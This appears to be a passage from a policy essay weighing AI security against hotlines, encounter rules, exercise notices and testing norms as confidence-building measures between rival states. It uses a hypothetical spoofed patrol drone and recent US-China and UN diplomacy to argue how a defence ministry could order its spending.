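| Rival's system | Loss L | Fixing it is better if q exceeds (p = 1%) | Fixing it is better if q exceeds (p = 20%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear warning | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Patrol drones at a disputed border | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Targeting software used only in war | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 2 in 5 |

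Rival states share an interest in securing each other's nuclear warning systems, because even a tiny chance of nuclear war by mistake outweighs the military advantage of a weakness in the other side's system. The shared interest is less clear for patrol drones, and there is hardly any for targeting software, except perhaps in protecting civilians and neutral states. For intelligence software that helps set alert levels, the shared interest is probably weaker than for nuclear warning but stronger than for patrol drones, depending on how closely the rival's nuclear commanders follow the software's reports.

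Rival states' shared interest in keeping each other's military AI secure shrinks as war becomes more likely. If the chance of war rises from 1% to 20%, the danger from a false alarm has to be twenty times as great before a state prefers its rival to be secure. A crisis may raise that danger too, but a government that expects to fight within weeks will still value its enemy's weaknesses more than usual. States should therefore make agreements about AI security while relations are calm.

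Even for nuclear warning systems, an appeal to common interest is also less persuasive to a state considering a first strike. Both sides benefit if neither system reports an attack that isn't happening, but such a state would want its rival's system to miss a real one. The best reply is that a country afraid of losing its ability to detect an attack may adopt launch on warning or authorise lower commanders to fire, which makes every false alarm more dangerous for its rival.

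Fujimoto and Benz similarly suggest that each country might insist that its adversary keep human control over its military systems, even if it distrusts the adversary's officers, because fully autonomous systems could be worse. In the same way, a government can want a rival's watch team to have working radar and enough time to think, whatever its opinion of the rival's leaders.

### Nuclear locks as a precedent

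The United States has helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer before. During the Cold War, it cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND explains that the aim was to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. The United States benefited directly, since a rogue Soviet officer might have fired at an American city.

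RAND attributes the Soviet success partly to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. It says a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, which was less successful even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk. A government might likewise rely more heavily on an AI warning system if it were more secure.

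Contact on civilian subjects may not be enough. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. If RAND is right that a lack of engagement still hindered cooperation on locks, the contacts that matter are probably those between the people who look after the weapons.

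Experts from rival states can also keep meeting when official engagement breaks down. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has derailed official engagement between China and the United States on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026 at the training centre outside Beijing that their governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

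The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The United States did not want to defeat the locks on Soviet weapons, but it may well want to fool a rival's AI in a war. Hardening a targeting model also makes it better at targeting, while a lock only restrains the weapon's owner. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The United States and China are also closer to equals in AI than they were in the early years of nuclear cooperation. Hecker describes China in that period as a latecomer eager to learn from a pre-eminent United States, while RAND counts China's AI systems among the most advanced in the world.

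The recipient would also have doubts, because nobody can reliably search a finished model for a backdoor the way engineers can take a lock apart to see how it works. A government would be foolish to connect a hardened model from its main rival to anything important. It could more safely accept a written hardening method and apply it to its own model and data.

The nearest equivalent to sharing PALs may be sharing advice on how to design a warning system. One government could recommend that another run its two warning channels on separate models, label exercise data permanently, and let watch officers see the original sensor readings. This advice is short, reveals no weakness in the sender's own systems and does not help anyone aim a missile. The recipient could check whether the advice makes sense, but the sender might never learn whether the recipient followed it.

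## Choosing between AI security and other confidence-building measures

A defence ministry with limited money has to weigh AI security against older confidence-building measures whose results are easier to observe. For example, a government may never learn whether a rival followed its advice on designing warning systems, but it soon learns whether the rival answers a hotline call. The main alternatives to AI security are crisis hotlines, rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, advance notice of tests and exercises, human control over nuclear use, and shared norms for testing.

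These measures act at different points on the path from a false output to a war.

| Measure | Where it acts | Does it work without a partner? | Can the other side check it? | What it does about honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | Before the false output | Yes | Hardly at all | Little, unless the same defence also catches faults |
| Crisis hotline | Between the rival's sighting and its response | No | Yes, it knows who called and who answered | As much as it does about attacks |
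| Encounter rules for autonomous vehicles | When a vehicle meets the other side's forces | Partly, since a state can announce rules for its own vehicles | Yes, by watching how they behave | Limits the harm from a stray vehicle, whatever sent it astray |
| Notice of tests and exercises | Before the rival interprets a movement | Partly, since a state can announce its own | Yes, by comparing the notice with events | Helps the rival recognise a departure from the plan |
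| Human control over nuclear use | Before a false warning leads to a launch | Yes | Hardly at all | Gives a person the chance to doubt the warning |
| Shared testing norms | Before the system enters service | Partly | Procedures sometimes, results rarely | A lot, because tests also find ordinary mistakes |

AI security is the only measure in the table aimed mainly at deliberate attacks. A hotline is equally useful after an attack, a software fault or a pilot's mistake, and the people using it don't need to know which one happened.

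### Rules for encounters and for nuclear launch

CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The proposal also drew on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed warships and privateers (private ships licensed to fight) when they were out of reach of their governments, as a drone is when it loses its radio link. Prize law covered which ships they could attack and how they had to identify themselves and treat captured crews. The agreement could also require states to give notice before sending autonomous vehicles into a disputed area, and could set up a hotline for incidents, so it would combine three of the measures in the table.

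The main advantage of rules about a drone's distance or speed is that other states can see whether the drone obeys them, although they cannot inspect its code. This avoids much of the problem of verifying promises about AI security. CNAS also suggested marking vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of agreed areas.

States may break such rules when the disadvantages of obeying them become too great. In the First World War, a submarine that followed prize law had to surface and expose itself to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet CNAS notes that incidents have continued. Some in China have shown interest in going further. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called for confidence-building measures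 that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

CNAS expects most states to sign a pledge of human control over nuclear launch only if it matches what they already do. That makes cheating relatively harmless, but it also means the pledge changes little. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want an automatic system to retaliate for them. If it gave up that option, it might be more tempted to fire early on an uncertain warning. The pledge also doesn't protect the sensors and intelligence tools that inform the person deciding whether to launch.

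### Where security appears in the published lists

CNAS sorts confidence-building measures into four groups: sharing information, allowing inspectors and observers, setting rules for military operations, and limiting forces' readiness. Its list of measures for AI includes security only as an aim of testing.

In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list the measures that the participants identified:

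- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- documents that describe a model and its risks
- content provenance and watermarks, which show where material came from
- collaborative red-teaming and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

Protecting models against attack is again not listed as a separate measure. Collaborative red-teaming comes closest, because two parties that attack a model together learn where it is weak. Provenance labels could also help an analyst notice a forged document. UNIDIR contributed only half a sentence, by Puscas, on cybersecurity guidelines.

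Security may be absent from these lists partly because they grew out of Cold War practice, which favoured steps that a rival could observe or take part in. The definitions of confidence-building measures also matter. CNAS defines them as actions by states to "build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict". Secret hardening can help prevent such conflict but cannot build trust. Shoker and colleagues use a definition based on reducing uncertainty among states, which secret hardening does not do.

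The workshop's definition is also broader because it allows companies to take part. A developer that published the results of attacks on its own model could be carrying out a confidence-building measure, even with no government involved. This is relevant to armed forces that run commercial models. Besides preventing accidental war, the participants' aims included limiting human rights abuses and the spread of unconventional weapons.

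Shoker and colleagues argue that companies can share safety research without giving away performance research, because the two are separate. However, RAND gives examples of safety methods that also make models more capable, which suggests that the separation is incomplete, especially for targeting models.

### What governments have agreed

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It is not legally binding, and although nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, China and Russia had not. Under the November 2023 version, states should ensure that the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI are rigorously tested throughout a system's life. This is the most widely supported security commitment in the field, but it sets no standard for the testing. A government could claim to meet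 it by testing a drone's passwords without checking whether a printed patch could fool its camera. The original version also called for human control over nuclear use, but the revised text omitted this.

Support for multilateral declarations has since weakened. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026 endorsed 20 principles, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine joined, but the United States and China did not. The United States had been among about 60 supporters of the previous summit's "blueprint for action" in 2024.

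The principles include robust testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception that could cover almost anything about how a force protects its models. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was not binding.

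The United Nations can bring in more states, but mostly on broad questions. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later, it adopted one on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. A total of 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

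Negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a proposal. Four days later, a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That draft covers only non-military AI, so UN members are now divided even on civilian subjects.

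| Process | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected | What it offers on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the US | China and Russia | Testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| REAIM principles, February 2026 | 35 states | The US and China, among others | Robust testing and risk assessment |
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | 128 states agreed to continue | The US, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules | No reported commitment |
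| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | The US and China | Nobody else takes part | An incident channel and a planned exchange on testing |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover how either side would protect its warning systems.

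In September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except in their terms for AI. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident or specifies whether military systems count.

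The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel as proposed. By the end of the month, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the dialogue had held its November session.

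Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement as applying to any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Only the first version would cover a drone's decision to change course. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can check its wording. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

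Even a clear and binding version would have made no difference to the false report about the Chinese ship, because people did read that report and act on it. Human involvement helps only if people have other evidence and time to look at it.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good.

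An incident channel also needs a source of incident reports. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary by Lee and Hedlin published in October, points out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China has stricter rules but divides oversight among several agencies. For military systems, the Pentagon would have more of the information itself, especially if Congress approves the incident-reporting programme in the House's defence bill, but it would still depend on suppliers to report faults in commercial models.

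Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators cannot easily decide which incidents the channel should cover or who should answer it.

### A spoofed drone in a disputed strait

Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, both claim part of a strait. Arden flies an unarmed, autonomous patrol drone 12 kilometres from the line Belmar regards as its border. A third state that wants the two to fight transmits false satellite-navigation signals.

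1. At 02:00, the signals begin to shift the drone's estimate of its position. The drone corrects its course and drifts towards Belmar by one kilometre a minute.
2. At 02:12, it crosses the line. Arden's screens still show it on its planned route.
3. At 02:20, a Belmar frigate shoots it down.
4. At 02:25, Arden's commanders conclude from the last recorded position that Belmar fired across the line without provocation.
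5. At 02:45, Arden's fighters take off, and Belmar puts its coastal missiles on alert.

States have disagreed over a drone's position before. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. Nothing public suggests that anyone spoofed the drone, but the episode shows how much can depend on a disputed position.

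Better security could stop the imagined crisis at 02:03. The drone would carry inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its own movements, without satellite signals. If this estimate differed from the satellite position by more than three kilometres, the drone would ignore the satellite signals and turn for home, while still about nine kilometres from the line. An attacker who shifted the signals slowly might keep the difference below three kilometres, but then could not push the drone across the line. This check works only while the inertial sensors' own error remains small, which is harder on a long flight. It would also catch many accidental faults in the satellite receiver.

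If Arden had announced the patrol, Belmar's officers would know at 02:12 that an unarmed drone was off its route. They might suspect a fault or decide that the notice had been a lie. The third state could use a public schedule to decide when to transmit, so Arden should send the notice privately and shortly before the flight.

An encounter rule that Arden's drones must stay ten kilometres from the line would achieve nothing, since the drone would calculate that it was already complying. A rule for Belmar's frigate would help more. It might require the crew to give a radio warning and then follow an unarmed drone unless it flew straight at a ship. The two navies could also agree on a signal that makes any patrol drone turn back. They would need to protect that signal, or the third state could use it to turn back every drone in the strait.

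The details of a rule can make the crisis worse. CNAS discusses a declaration that an autonomous vehicle will fire back if someone fires at it. The situation could be stable if every state kept to such a rule and nobody fired first. But under this rule, an armed version of Arden's drone would have returned fire at 02:20 from inside territory that Belmar claims, and might have killed Belmar's sailors.

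A telephone call at 02:25 might begin badly, because each side would honestly insist on a different position for the drone. But Belmar could read out its radar track and Arden could compare it with its own coastal radar, which would give Arden evidence that did not come from the deceived drone. A call at 02:12 would be better, because it might save the drone. Only duty officers could call that early, so a line between presidents would not be enough.

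Shared testing norms would have helped before the patrol began. If both navies had tested drones against false navigation signals, Arden might have fitted the inertial check, and Belmar's officers would have known that a straying drone may be following false signals. A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons would not have helped that night. It would protect against the worst outcome, but only if either state had nuclear weapons and the fighting continued.

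### The case for putting communication first

Hardening protects against the attacks that engineers anticipated. If Arden had secured its drone's navigation and the third state had fooled the camera instead, a call between the two navies could still have helped. A call can also correct errors in systems without AI, or a misreading by Belmar, whose equipment Arden cannot harden.

Hotlines are cheap and don't require either side to reveal how its systems work. The United States and the Soviet Union arranged theirs in less than a year, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement took five years to negotiate.

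### The case for putting security first

A hotline works only if the rival answers, whereas hardening military AI systems against attack works without the rival's cooperation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. A rival that wants to show anger, or suspects a trick, may do the same in the next crisis.

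Some systems also act too fast for anyone to use a hotline first. The air-defence system in Puscas's example had eight seconds to respond to the glare on the horizon, so only changes made beforehand could have helped. A government that trusts a false output has no reason to call to check it, and may instead use the hotline to deliver an ultimatum. The hotline needs protection as well, since an attacker who can forge a voice or an incident notice could use it to spread a second falsehood.

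A simple calculation shows when each argument is stronger. Let h be the share of the escalation risk from a border incident that a call removes, and a the chance that both sides actually use the line. Let s be the share of incidents that security work prevents. If all incidents are equally dangerous, security reduces the risk more when

s > a × h.

Suppose a call halves the risk, so h = 50%, and spoofing causes a quarter of all intrusions while accidental faults cause the rest. A defence that stops 80% of the spoofing and none of the faults gives s = 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The hotline then reduces the risk more than the defence does if the two sides use it in more than 40% of incidents.

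Now suppose that the defence also catches half of the honest faults, as the inertial check might. This gives

s = (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 57.5%,

and security does more even if the rival always answers. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a ministry should look first for defences that also catch ordinary faults. They leave out cost, which usually favours the telephone.

### An order for a ministry with limited funds

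Arden's ministry could spread its money as follows.

1. It offers Belmar a line between the two navies' duty officers, with interpreters and a monthly practice call. If Arden has nuclear weapons, it also restates that people alone decide on their use, which costs nothing if that is already its policy.
2. It fits the inertial check to the few drones that patrol the strait, and leaves the rest of the fleet for later.
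3. It starts sending Belmar private notice of patrols, without waiting for Belmar to do the same.
4. It opens talks on encounter rules, beginning with warnings before anyone fires at an unarmed vehicle.
5. It works on testing norms, first with allies and then with Belmar if relations allow.

The first two steps can run at the same time because diplomats and naval officers arrange the line while engineers change the drones. Testing norms come last because agreement takes a long time and they will help in the strait only when new drones enter service. The ministry should not wait until then to run its own tests.

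If Belmar refuses the line or ignores the practice calls, the ministry should move the line's funding to the drones and keep the offer open. For any system that must respond within seconds or minutes, such as air defence or missile warning, the ministry should put hardening and an independent source of evidence ahead of the telephone line, because the officers on duty may have to decide before anyone in the other capital answers.
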